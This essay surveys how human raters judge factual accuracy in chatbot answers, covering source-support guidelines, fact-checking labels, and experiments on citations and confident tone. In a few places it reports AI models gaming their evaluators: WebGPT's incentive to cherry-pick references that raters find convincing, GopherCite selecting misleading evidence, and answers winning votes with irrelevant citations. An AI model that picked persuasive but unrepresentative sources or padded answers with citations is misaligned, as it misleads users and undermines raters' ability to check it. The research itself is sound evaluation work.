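Mercor's raters write their own requests, so unlike Google's raters, they can ask about things they know. A vet whose topic is cattle diseases, for example, can choose one she treats every week. But Mercor also tells raters to avoid yes-or-no questions and very specific ones, and to write open-ended requests that lead to detailed answers. The vet will recognise a wrong treatment in the reply, but if the chatbot responds to her request for detail by adding that the disease cost Danish farmers 40 million euros in 2019,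 she may not know whether that is true.

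## Guidelines that ask only whether a source supports the claim

Mercor's vet doesn't know what the cattle disease cost Danish farmers in 2019, and finding out could take longer than the rest of the task. But if the chatbot had quoted a sentence from a report as its source, she could check in a few seconds whether that sentence contained the figure of 40 million euros. She would then know whether the source supported the claim, but not whether the figure was right.

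Some guidelines have raters judge only whether a source supports the claim, or give that question most of the weight. This gives raters a definite way to handle a claim they cannot check. If it has no source, it counts against the answer, even if nobody could ever find out whether it is true.

### WebGPT's seven steps

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages and write answers that cite them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The references were meant to let raters judge accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

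Raters compared two answers as follows:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful the information at each level of support is, and on coherence.
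7. Weigh everything up and choose the more useful answer, or call them equally good.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Raters were to use their best judgement for the final choice, but the team gave them a rough order of priorities. Whether an answer contained unsupported information came first, ahead of whether it dealt with the main question.

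Under these rules, a rater can mark the squirrel example's claim about eleven failed attempts as unsupported without searching, because it has no reference and is hardly common knowledge. The shorter answer then has the advantage if its own advice is supported.

However, the reward model learned only from the final choice. The team merged "much better" with "better", and found that training the model to predict the other marks as well didn't make it significantly more accurate. For most of the project, raters could also submit only the final choice in 90 percent of tasks. Raters who did so might have chosen an answer without looking closely at its references.

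The raters usually had a university degree, earned an hourly wage and took about 10 minutes per comparison, far longer than Google gave Bard's raters. They agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's raters did without references. The questions were different, so this isn't a fair test of references, but they clearly didn't remove all disagreement about which answer was better.

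For one evaluation, the team went back to asking raters whether claims were true. The team compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit. Because Reddit answers rarely cite sources, it removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters, whose much shorter instructions told them to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious to them. The raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues trusted this result less than their comparisons with references, partly because checking an answer often takes expertise even with a search engine.

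### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Their team at Google called it "Attributable to Identified Sources". Slightly simplified, a sentence *s* meets the definition if:

- the AI system provides a source *P* along with it,
- a reader can understand *s* in its context,
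- *s* makes a statement that can stand on its own once the context is filled in, and
- an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot replies, "He was 25 years old." The rater first interprets the reply in context, as saying that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. If the source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the statement passes, because the rater can calculate his age from the two dates.

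Raters first see the answer without the source and decide whether they understand all of it. If they do, they see the source and decide whether it fully supports the answer. The team hid the source at first because raters might otherwise use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer.

Raters had to apply the test strictly. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened and the answer gives "late 1904", the answer fails. They also had to ignore whether the source was "correct or trustworthy", because the team left that judgment to a separate task. WebGPT's raters had to consider both support and trustworthiness.

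Raters could flag a task instead of rating it if they needed expert knowledge to understand the source. The guidelines give the example of a table of the chemical reactions in the Krebs cycle, part of how cells produce energy. Google later withdrew a similar rule from Gemini's raters, but the rule here depended on whether raters understood the source, not on whether they knew the answer.

Nine full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, did the work after training, with five of them judging each text. The table gives their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

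| Type of text | Is it understandable? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in conversations (QReCC dataset) | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Answers in conversations (Wizard of Wikipedia dataset) | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 |

The raters agreed with each other fairly well on support for all four datasets. They agreed less well with two of the researchers, who rated 50 examples each from two of the datasets and settled on joint answers. Alpha for support was 0.54 on the QReCC answers and 0.61 on the summaries. Alpha for whether the summaries were understandable was −0.04, no better than chance.

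Many of the disagreements were about vague wording, such as when a source mentions only "Mayer" but the answer names the singer John Mayer. The researchers tended to be strict in such cases, while the raters tended to be lenient. So even this narrower question leaves room for judgement, and the raters agreed with one another partly because they shared this leniency.

### VetScore and the doubtful source

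The guideline in *VetScore*, from August 2026, applies the same principle to medical advice for animals. Raters answer Yes to a claim if the quoted excerpts support it or if the raters can reasonably infer it from the excerpts. A claim gets a Yes if it is "supported by the excerpt even if you suspect the source is wrong", and a true claim gets a No if the excerpts don't support it.

*ragR* (2026), which describes software for evaluating AI answers based on retrieved documents, has a similar rule. Its two raters had to rely on the most literal evidence in front of them and not fill gaps with their own knowledge.

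VetScore's raters had to set aside their own knowledge of the subject. Six were practising vets and 12 were students or recent graduates. The team took 67 questions from a real veterinary question service, such as whether long-term use of a painkiller is safe for cats, and had six AI models answer them using research articles. It then picked passages at random, dropped those whose quotations it couldn't find in the cited article, and had a language model split the rest into 4,068 claims. Three raters judged each claim.

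Raters found that the excerpts did not support almost half of the claims, although the quotations were real. Many of those claims may still be true, and the cited article may support some of them in another paragraph. Raters saw only the article's title and an excerpt, and the excerpts averaged 128 characters, which is shorter than many sentences.

In a separate task, raters scored from 1 to 5 how much harm a claim could do if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. They didn't see the excerpts and had to ignore whether the claim was correct. A drug dose gets a 5, while the number of dogs in a study gets a 2. The final score for a passage is:

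score = 1 − (total weight of unsupported claims) / (total weight of all claims)

The weight of a claim is its harm score raised to the power of 2.426. The team chose this exponent so that a claim scored 5 weighs as much as four claims scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 combined. Suppose a passage contains a dose, with a weight of about 50, and the number of dogs in the study, with a weight of about 5. If the excerpts support only the number of dogs, the passage scores about 0.1. If they support only the dose, it scores about 0.9. The weighting lowers the score sharply when a dose lacks a source, but it doesn't make it any easier to find out whether the dose is right.

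Agreement among the raters, measured by alpha, was 0.62 for support and 0.47 for harm. The team's analysis suggests that the disagreement about harm arose mainly because some raters were consistently stricter than others. AI judges predicted the raters' verdicts on support fairly well, with a correlation of up to 0.80, but weaker ones were too lenient. Four of them found only about 20 percent of the claims unsupported.

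Splitting a passage into claims also lets raters separately judge the parts of a sentence that a source only partly supports. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Thomas Renn built the mill in 1846 and lost two fingers in its machinery", and cites the county register, which mentions only the builder and the date. VetScore's raters would give the first claim a Yes and the second a No.

Other evaluations rate the whole sentence. Two of them belong to TREC, a series of tests of search technology organised by the US standards agency NIST. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support, so the sentence about Renn would get half a point. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) would count it as unsupported, because the label "partially supported" doesn't show which part lacks support. Leaving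 out the detail about the fingers would therefore raise a chatbot's score more under the second rule.

### One claim, four outcomes

The rater's verdict on support and the truth of the claim can combine in four ways. Suppose the chatbot tells Mercor's vet that the disease cost Danish farmers 40 million euros in 2019, and cites an article in a farming magazine. Under VetScore's rule, the possible outcomes are:

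| Is the claim true? | What the article contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The figure of 40 million euros | Yes |
| Yes | Only a remark that the disease is expensive | No |
| No, the cost was 40 million kroner (about 5 million euros) | "40 million euros", because the journalist mixed up the currencies | Yes |
| No, the cost was 40 million kroner | "40 million kroner", which the chatbot misread | No |

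The rule's main strength is that if the chatbot misread the article, the rater can catch the error without knowing anything about Danish farming. A rater who relied on their impression of the answer would probably have accepted the figure.

The answer loses credit for a true claim if the article doesn't contain the figure. A chatbot trained on such ratings would have to find a better source or leave the figure out. That seems reasonable for a precise number but less so for things most readers know, which is presumably why WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge.

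Under the rule, raters also answer No both when the article doesn't mention a claim and when it contradicts one. Fact-checkers often give these two cases separate labels.

If raters check only whether a source supports a claim, they will pass a claim that repeats a journalist's mistake. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had a rule against this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which describes how they trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs up its answers with quotations. Their raters could mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true, and had to mark it as unsupported if they happened to know it was false.

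Under this rule, a vet who knew the real cost would reject the claim. But if she didn't know it and found the article convincing, she would accept the claim, just as VetScore's raters would. The exception therefore catches only errors that raters recognise, so it doesn't help with claims they can't check. It also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because two people who read the same article correctly could give different verdicts. WebGPT's raters might have rejected the claim if they distrusted the magazine, but not if it was respected.

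### Who chooses the source

Judging whether a source supports a claim is much more feasible for a layperson than judging whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues' raters had no special knowledge of the subjects. With practice, they took an average of 73 seconds to judge an answer in a conversation and a little over four minutes to judge a news summary, including the time to read the source.

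Somebody still has to decide which sources to trust, and a rating of whether a source supports a claim doesn't show whether anyone did. If a developer reports that sources support 95 percent of its chatbot's claims, readers may assume that 95 percent are true.

WebGPT supported at least one false answer by quoting an unreliable source. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, the model answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The team had instructed its raters to consider whether sources were trustworthy, but suspected that the training questions were too different from those in TruthfulQA, the test of common myths that included this question.

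Menick and colleagues had the same problem with GopherCite. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions, but its results on TruthfulQA showed that supported answers can be false. The model sometimes selected misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources.

VetScore's models could use only articles from PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. Limiting a chatbot to good sources helps, but the chatbot can still mislead by citing them selectively. Suppose one small trial found that a supplement helps dogs with arthritis and nine larger trials found that it doesn't. An answer that quotes only the small trial could get a Yes for every claim. The rater would have to know about the other nine to notice the problem, and VetScore doesn't measure omissions.

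Training can make this worse. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in its tendency to accept a question's assumptions. OpenAI concluded that citations would eventually not be enough for judging accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people find persuasive. It hoped to counter this with debate, in which models look for evidence for and against a claim.

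That would give the rater more information, but someone would still have to judge which side had the better evidence. For a disputed medical question, that judgment requires some of the expertise that the simpler method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Under a guideline that covers only support, sentences copied from an article would also rate above a journalist's summary, because good writers often include information that isn't in their source. Rashkin and colleagues tested news summaries based on journalists' own highlights, and the articles fully supported only 54 percent of the summaries that raters could understand. For three AI systems, the figure was between 87 and 99 percent, and it was highest for a system that only copied sentences from the article. One journalist had mentioned that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league. The article left this out, probably because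 sports fans already knew it.

### Citations that win votes without supporting anything

These guidelines require raters to read the source. Preference data also comes from the votes of ordinary users, who don't have to read it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what such users prefer. On their website, people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models that could search the web, and could vote for the better one. In seven weeks, the team collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,650 votes from users in 136 countries.

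Answers with more citations tended to win. To see whether it mattered what the citations led to, the team took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. The page could support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant to it. The team then estimated how strongly the number of each kind was associated with winning votes:

- For supporting citations, the coefficient was 0.29, where a positive number means that answers with more of them won more often.
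- For irrelevant citations, it was 0.27, almost the same.
- For contradicting citations, there was no significant effect in either direction.

Some of the irrelevant pages were only loosely related to the claim. In other cases, the model had invented a connection or gone slightly beyond what the page contained. A user who didn't open the link couldn't have known this, and the farming magazine's remark that the disease is expensive would have looked as good as an article with the actual figure.

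The users also judged sources differently from Google's search raters, who treat Wikipedia articles as evidence of a website's reputation. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse with users, and answers that cited blogs, social media or technical forums did slightly better. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since Wikipedia articles can be too broad or out of date for a question about last night's match.

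Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Longer answers also won more votes and have room for more citations, so users may partly have been rewarding length or detail. A language model did the labelling and may have misjudged some pages.

An experiment gives better evidence that citations themselves affect trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

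Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that the sources were poor, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. Either way, a citation can make an answer more convincing to people who never check the citation.

Raters following a guideline like Rashkin and colleagues' would catch the random citations, because they have to compare the source with the answer. Search Arena's voters weren't told to do this, and Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. They suggest that developers training reward models on these votes could combine the votes with separate measures of accuracy and of whether the citations support the claims.

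## Fact-checking protocols with a label for missing evidence

Fact-checking datasets usually have a label for missing evidence, in addition to labels like the Yes and No that VetScore's raters use. A rater who searches for evidence that squirrels give up after eleven attempts, and finds none, can use this label.

### Which claims can get a verdict

Before anyone can label a claim, someone has to decide whether evidence could settle it. Metropolitansky and Larson adopt a definition from earlier research of a fact as something that "can be objectively verified as true or false". The claim about the left-handed baker meets this definition because a diary or a portrait could have settled it. A claim can therefore be verifiable in principle even if no rater can ever check it.

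Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a program that uses a language model to split AI answers into claims. It removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence and keeps the rest, but some sentences are ambiguous. In one of their examples, John emphasizes the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". A recording of his speech could confirm the point about mentorship if John made it himself, but there is nothing to check if the writer added it as a comment. When the context doesn't show which reading is right, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking a claim that nobody made, but it leaves ambiguous sentences entirely unchecked.

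### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, uses the three usual labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. Its makers wrote the claims themselves, based on Wikipedia, and altered existing sentences to produce false ones. Wikipedia was also the only source of evidence, so the search had clear limits.

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 real-world claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for claims that are true but misleading. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" gets this label if she has only ever run unopposed.

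An AVeriTeC rater breaks the claim into questions and answers them from web pages, preferably ones the original fact-checkers linked to. The rater must base the verdict on these questions and answers, even if the fact-checkers reached a different one. Another rater then sees only the claim, a few details such as its date, and the collected questions and answers, and gives a second verdict. If the verdicts differ, new raters gather more evidence. If the verdicts still differ, the team discards the claim.

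Raters who haven't found enough evidence after ten minutes may stop and give a verdict. They then have to decide whether the missing evidence counts against the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that many fact-checking organisations call a claim false if nothing supports it. AVeriTeC's raters should normally choose "not enough evidence" instead, but they may choose "refuted" if the claim is extremely unlikely in light of what they found. Two of the examples in the guidelines show the difference:

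- "Shakira is Canadian." Raters can refute this. There is a wealth of information about the singer, all of it pointing to Colombia and Spain, and a link to Canada would have turned up.
- Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Raters find no earlier curfew, but the records of one might not be online, so they choose "not enough evidence".

This test is better than Google's rule about claims that seem "wildly improbable". The claim about a Canadian singer is plausible, but the lack of evidence counts against it because such evidence ought to exist. Nobody would expect to find a record of which hand a village baker used in 1790, so under the same test, that claim gets "not enough evidence", however plausible it sounds.

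The test requires raters to work out where evidence would normally appear, which takes more thought than typing the claim into a search engine. In the guidelines' example of good work, a rater checking a claim about an announcement by India's central bank first found out where the bank publishes its announcements and then looked there.

Only 6 to 9 percent of AVeriTeC's claims, depending on the part of the dataset, were labeled "not enough evidence", while more than half were labeled refuted. Journalists tend to pick claims that are false or misleading, and presumably ones they think they can check. The claims in a chatbot's answer haven't been selected this way.

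### What AI answers contain

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* shows how different the situation is for AI answers. Its dataset, JSFactCheckBench, starts from 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The team collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models, and another model split the answers into claims. After the team removed duplicates and garbled text, 1,913 claims remained.

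Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a stated date, normally the day the team collected the evidence, because the answers to 46 percent of the questions could change over time. They could use only pages the team had collected in advance, up to ten per claim.

These pages came from a list of 1,397 permitted web domains, including government, university, newspaper and company sites. The team left out blogs, as well as two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict. The raters therefore didn't have to research anyone's reputation, as Google's search raters do. But the team approved whole domains rather than single pages, so a company's website could serve as evidence about its own products.

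The raters' labels came out as follows:

| Label | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Japan has announced no decision to end a certain gift tax exemption in 2024 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | Ohtani, the baseball player, was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994 | 29.2% |
| Unevaluable | The government should be more transparent | 9.1% |

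"Unevaluable" is for statements that no evidence could settle. These include value judgements, hypothetical statements, the chatbot's remarks about itself, and vague comparisons such as "a large budget". If the chatbot states the size of the budget, the claim can be checked and gets one of the other labels.

Almost three claims in ten stated a fact that the raters could neither confirm nor refute. The raters nearly always had pages to read, since only two claims had no candidate page and the average was more than nine per claim, but the pages lacked the information they needed. For example, a profile of Ohtani usually gives his date of birth but not the minute he was born.

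The raters also marked whether each claim directly answered the question or only added related information, like the eleven attempts in the squirrel example. They chose "Not enough information" for 29 percent of the direct answers and 28 percent of the additions, so the direct answers were no easier to check.

These figures depend on how thoroughly the team searched. A fairly small language model wrote a single search query for each claim, and the team excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken raters too much time. Raters also couldn't use paywalled pages. The claim about the safety standard for ski lifts would therefore get the same label as the one about the baker's left hand, although anyone who bought the standard could settle it. AVeriTeC's raters have to write down what information is missing, which would distinguish the two claims.

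JSFactCheckBench also makes an exception for claims that something didn't happen. If none of the pages mentions the event, raters mark the claim as supported and add a comment. This is practical because organisations rarely publish what they haven't announced. But under this rule, raters would also mark as supported the claim that Kenya had no nationwide curfew before Covid-19 if ten web pages didn't mention one, while AVeriTeC's raters would have said there wasn't enough evidence.

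### When only one rater finds the evidence

The team then merged the three raters' labels into one:

1. If some raters chose "supported" or "refuted" and others chose "not enough information", the label with evidence wins.
2. If raters were split between "supported" and "refuted", the majority wins.
3. "Unevaluable" counts only if all three raters chose it.

This settled 98 percent of the labels, and two more annotators discussed the remaining claims.

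Suppose three raters check the claim that vinegar is safe on marble. Two read a few pages, find nothing and choose "not enough information". The third keeps reading and, on the ninth page, finds a stonemason's warning about the acid in vinegar. The final label is "refuted", although the other two raters disagreed. HelpSteer3-Preference's filter, which drops outlying ratings, could have removed the only rating based on that warning.

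Siding with the minority is reasonable here because the raters aren't really contradicting one another. Two reported finding nothing, and the third quoted a passage that anyone can read.

The rule compensates well for evidence that raters overlook. If each of the three raters has a 30 percent chance of missing a decisive passage, independently of the others, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. The rule works less well when raters see evidence that isn't there. If each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reading support into pages that don't settle a claim, at least one of the three will do so about 14 percent of the time, and the rule will adopt that rater's label.

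Two annotators later relabelled 50 claims using the passages the original raters had chosen, so they could catch misreadings of those passages but couldn't find passages that all three raters had missed.

### What $7.50 pays for

Checking each claim cost $7.50, or $2.50 for each of three raters. Each rater took about three minutes, including the time to read the question and the full answer. The team writes that it verified the claims from scratch, meaning that nobody had checked them before. Software had already split up the answers and searched the web, so the raters were paid to find the right passage in a small set of pages and decide what it showed.

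Even so, the costs add up quickly:

- An answer contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking one answer cost about 11.3 × $7.50, or $85.
- A preference comparison has at least two answers, which makes about $170.
- At nine minutes of work per claim, the comparison would take almost three and a half hours.

Checking all 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference this way would cost almost $7 million, if the answers were of similar length.

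Using one rater per claim would cut the cost of the comparison to about $57, but no second or third rater would catch what the first one missed. Checking only the claims that directly answer the question, which were about a quarter of the total, would cost around $43 per comparison with three raters, but would leave side details such as the eleven failed attempts unchecked.

The team also tested six language models, which are far cheaper than human raters, on the same claims. When given the text of the page the raters had relied on, the models chose the right label 65 to 75 percent of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

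In these tests, the four smaller models did much worse when they also saw the question and the full answer. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54 percent of claims as supported when it had only the claim and the deciding passage, and 93 percent when it had the full answer too, even though its instructions told it not to be influenced by how plausible the answer was. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed much less. The human raters also read the full answer before they judged each claim, so it would be useful to know whether it swayed them.

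### What happens to the extra label

Even when raters label missing evidence carefully, the score depends on how the developer counts those labels. Suppose the shorter squirrel answer contains five supported claims, and the longer one contains the same five plus the claim about eleven attempts. If the developer leaves out claims labeled "not enough information", both answers score 100 percent, and the invented detail doesn't lower the score. If the developer counts such claims as wrong, the longer answer drops to 83 percent, even if the claim about eleven attempts is true.

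In JSFactCheckBench, raters found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough information. The answers' accuracy is 79 percent if the claims without enough information are left out, and 53 percent if they are counted as wrong.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that checks its facts while it writes. The team also tested whether people agreed with VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker that compares claims with Google search results. Six people judged sentences as factual, nonfactual or "unable to decide". The team dropped the 25 of 120 judgements marked "unable to decide" before calculating agreement.

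Raters were instructed to use "unable to decide" for sentences that contained no claims. A sentence counted as factual only if the rater could find sources for everything in it, so a sentence with an uncheckable claim presumably belonged under "nonfactual". But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that raters might have chosen "unable to decide" for various reasons. If some raters used it for claims they couldn't check, the team removed the cases on which people and software were most likely to disagree, and the reported agreement, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.65, may be slightly too high.

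Merging missing evidence with falsehood is more common. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had raters compare 560 claims from AI answers with sets of news articles. The raters had separate labels for "at least one part is refuted" and "insufficient evidence", and the instructions stressed that a lack of evidence isn't a refutation. The researchers later combined the two labels as "not fully supported". This suited their goal of detecting claims that a chatbot had added to its sources, but the combined label doesn't show which claims the articles contradicted.

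VeriTrail's form also had a separate column where raters could mark themselves as uncertain, and they were told they would not be penalised for using it. This is useful because a rater's uncertainty is different from missing evidence. A rater can be certain that ten articles don't mention India's population, or can find a relevant sentence and not know whether it is strong enough to count as support.

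The five raters agreed more on claims where none of them reported uncertainty in the column. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.68 on those claims, which made up 56 percent of the total, and 0.38 on the rest. The raters evidently had some idea which of their judgements were unreliable. When the researchers' earlier annotators sorted factual claims from other sentences, agreement likewise rose from 0.72 to 0.86 for high-confidence judgements.

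Automatic fact-checkers often merge the labels too. In an October 2026 audit, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues retested several ways of training chatbots to be more accurate, with VeriScore as one of their measures. Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand, using web search results and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They could choose "cannot tell from evidence", but the team counted that label as unsupported when comparing the results with VeriScore's, as VeriScore does.

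On claims where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones, so both found support for about a third of the claims labeled "unsupported". The sample is small, and the two people agreed on only 78 percent of claims, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that VeriScore's "supported" verdicts are considerably more reliable than its "unsupported" ones.

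A claim's label also depends on where the fact-checker looks. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The change of source didn't make the other claims any less true, so a chatbot that loses points for every unsupported claim will learn to avoid facts that aren't in Wikipedia as well as made-up claims.

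### Can raters use the label to save effort?

"Not enough information" takes the most work to assign honestly, but it is also the easiest label to assign without doing that work. JSFactCheckBench's raters went through the pages in order and stopped as soon as one settled the claim, so a conscientious rater had to look at every page before choosing this label. A lazy rater could choose it without opening any, and wouldn't have to supply a link or a quotation, as raters normally did for the labels with evidence. VeriTrail's form had the same weakness, since "insufficient evidence" was the only verdict on a claim that didn't require a quotation. Its raters earned an hourly wage, however, so they had less to gain from rushing.

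The average time of three minutes per label gives some reason to doubt that raters read the pages closely. A rater who spent all three minutes looking through nine or ten pages would have had no more than 20 seconds for each. That may be enough to search a page for a name or a number, but not to read a government report.

None of this proves that raters cheated, and the 29 percent share can't settle the question because it comes from the merged labels. Under the merging rule, one lazy rater does little damage, since either of the other two can override the label by finding the evidence. This protection fails only if neither of them finds it, but using three raters triples the cost of labeling.

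AVeriTeC gives raters less reason to choose "not enough evidence" just to avoid searching, because its protocol makes that label almost as much work. Raters have to write questions before giving any verdict, preferably at least two, and mark the ones they can't answer. The rater who gives the second verdict has to explain what evidence is missing. If one rater reached a verdict and the other chose "not enough evidence", the next rater has to try to find more evidence before siding with the latter.

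A company could also include some claims for which it already has the evidence and see which raters fail to find it. That would be cheaper than having three people check every claim. Removing the label would be the worst solution, because a rater who doesn't feel like searching would guess.

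## Experiments on how raters judge claims they have not checked

Guessing would do little harm if raters usually guessed right. Researchers have measured how often they do, either by planting errors in answers or by comparing raters' verdicts with those of people who checked more carefully. Most participants were crowdworkers with little or no training, so a company's regular raters may do better.

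### How much a factual error lowers the score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, wanted to know what an overall quality score actually reflects. They collected 900 texts by four language models and by human writers, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Two groups of raters then judged the same texts:

- One group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as factual errors, repetition, bad formatting or refusing a reasonable request. The instructions told these raters to "use Wikipedia or Google" to check facts.
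- The other group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. They could use any criteria they thought important, and their instructions didn't mention checking facts.

Hosking and colleagues used the first group's error marks to predict the second group's scores:

predicted score = score of a text without errors − sum of the weights of its errors

The weight of an error is the number of points by which it lowers the score. The researchers used Lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero if that type of error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The four types with zero weight each appeared in fewer than 1 percent of texts, too few to show whether raters care about them.

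The raters who gave overall scores may have missed the factual errors rather than forgiven them, since nobody had told them to look anything up. The error marks were also less reliable for facts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. If many of the marks for factual errors were wrong, the regression would understate how much such errors affected the score.

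Even the raters told to check facts can't have checked many. They earned £0.60 for marking the errors in two texts, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on both. They also had to look for nine other types of error in each text in that time.

The form's only question was whether the text was factually incorrect, yes or no, with no option for a claim that a rater had looked up without success. A rater who searched for the squirrels' eleven failed attempts and found nothing would probably have answered no, because they hadn't found an error, and the claim would then have counted as correct.

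### A correct answer to the wrong question

To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer the same model had written for a different request. For example, a user might ask how to descale a kettle, and the rater would see instructions for pruning roses. Raters gave the mismatched answer a lower overall score than the answer beside it more than 97 percent of the time, so most of them were reading the texts.

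Instructions for pruning roses are just as accurate when the user asked about a kettle, and the guideline told raters to judge facts "regardless of what the request said". Raters rightly marked answers that didn't match the request as irrelevant, and they didn't find more repetition or bad formatting in them. But they did mark more factual errors and self-contradictions.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which influences how they judge each type of error. Some raters may also have skimmed the guideline and taken "incorrect" to mean that the text didn't answer the question. In both cases, asking about accuracy separately doesn't stop other qualities of the answer from affecting the accuracy rating.

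The test shows only that raters give a bad answer too little credit for accuracy. They could plausibly give a good answer too much credit in the same way, but mismatched answers can't show this.

### Errors in a confident tone

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of 1,500 new texts by giving the models instructions that the raters didn't see. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use simple or complex language. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the texts as intended.

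This time the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. Leaving out refusals, they found the following rates of factual errors:

| Tone | Texts that raters marked as containing a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
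| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters thought the assertive texts were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. The cautious texts probably had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

If the researchers' rates are right, raters caught at most about one in eleven errors in assertive texts, but may have caught more than half of those in cautious texts.

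A lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of this. Raters were also more likely to miss errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones when the text misrepresented information from the request, such as the news article it was supposed to summarise. The researchers found this fault in 19.3 percent of assertive texts, while the raters found it in 2.6 percent. For cautious texts, the figures were 14.6 and 8.5 percent. A rater can catch these errors by comparing two texts on the same screen, so an assertive tone seems to discourage even easy checks.

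The researchers' percentages are imprecise because each comes from about 60 texts at most, with 300 examples spread over five versions. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is only two or three texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is probably too large for either problem to explain.

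The models date from 2023. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes in such texts, but raters wouldn't necessarily find a larger share of those that remain. A more recent study also suggests that people can find a misleading chatbot more informative than an honest one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots were based on several leading models. People rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

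These people were having a conversation rather than rating answers for pay, and nobody had asked them to check anything. The result was partly encouraging, because arguing against a theory led to more large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one.

Assertive texts also got better scores in the second experiment. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed and 0.53 with how complex its language seemed. That could be a problem for developers who train models on such scores. But raters may also perceive a text as confident because it is good. The hidden instructions also sometimes changed more than the tone. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model said it had little information about it and explained how to make regular gin instead, which deserved a lower score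 regardless of tone.

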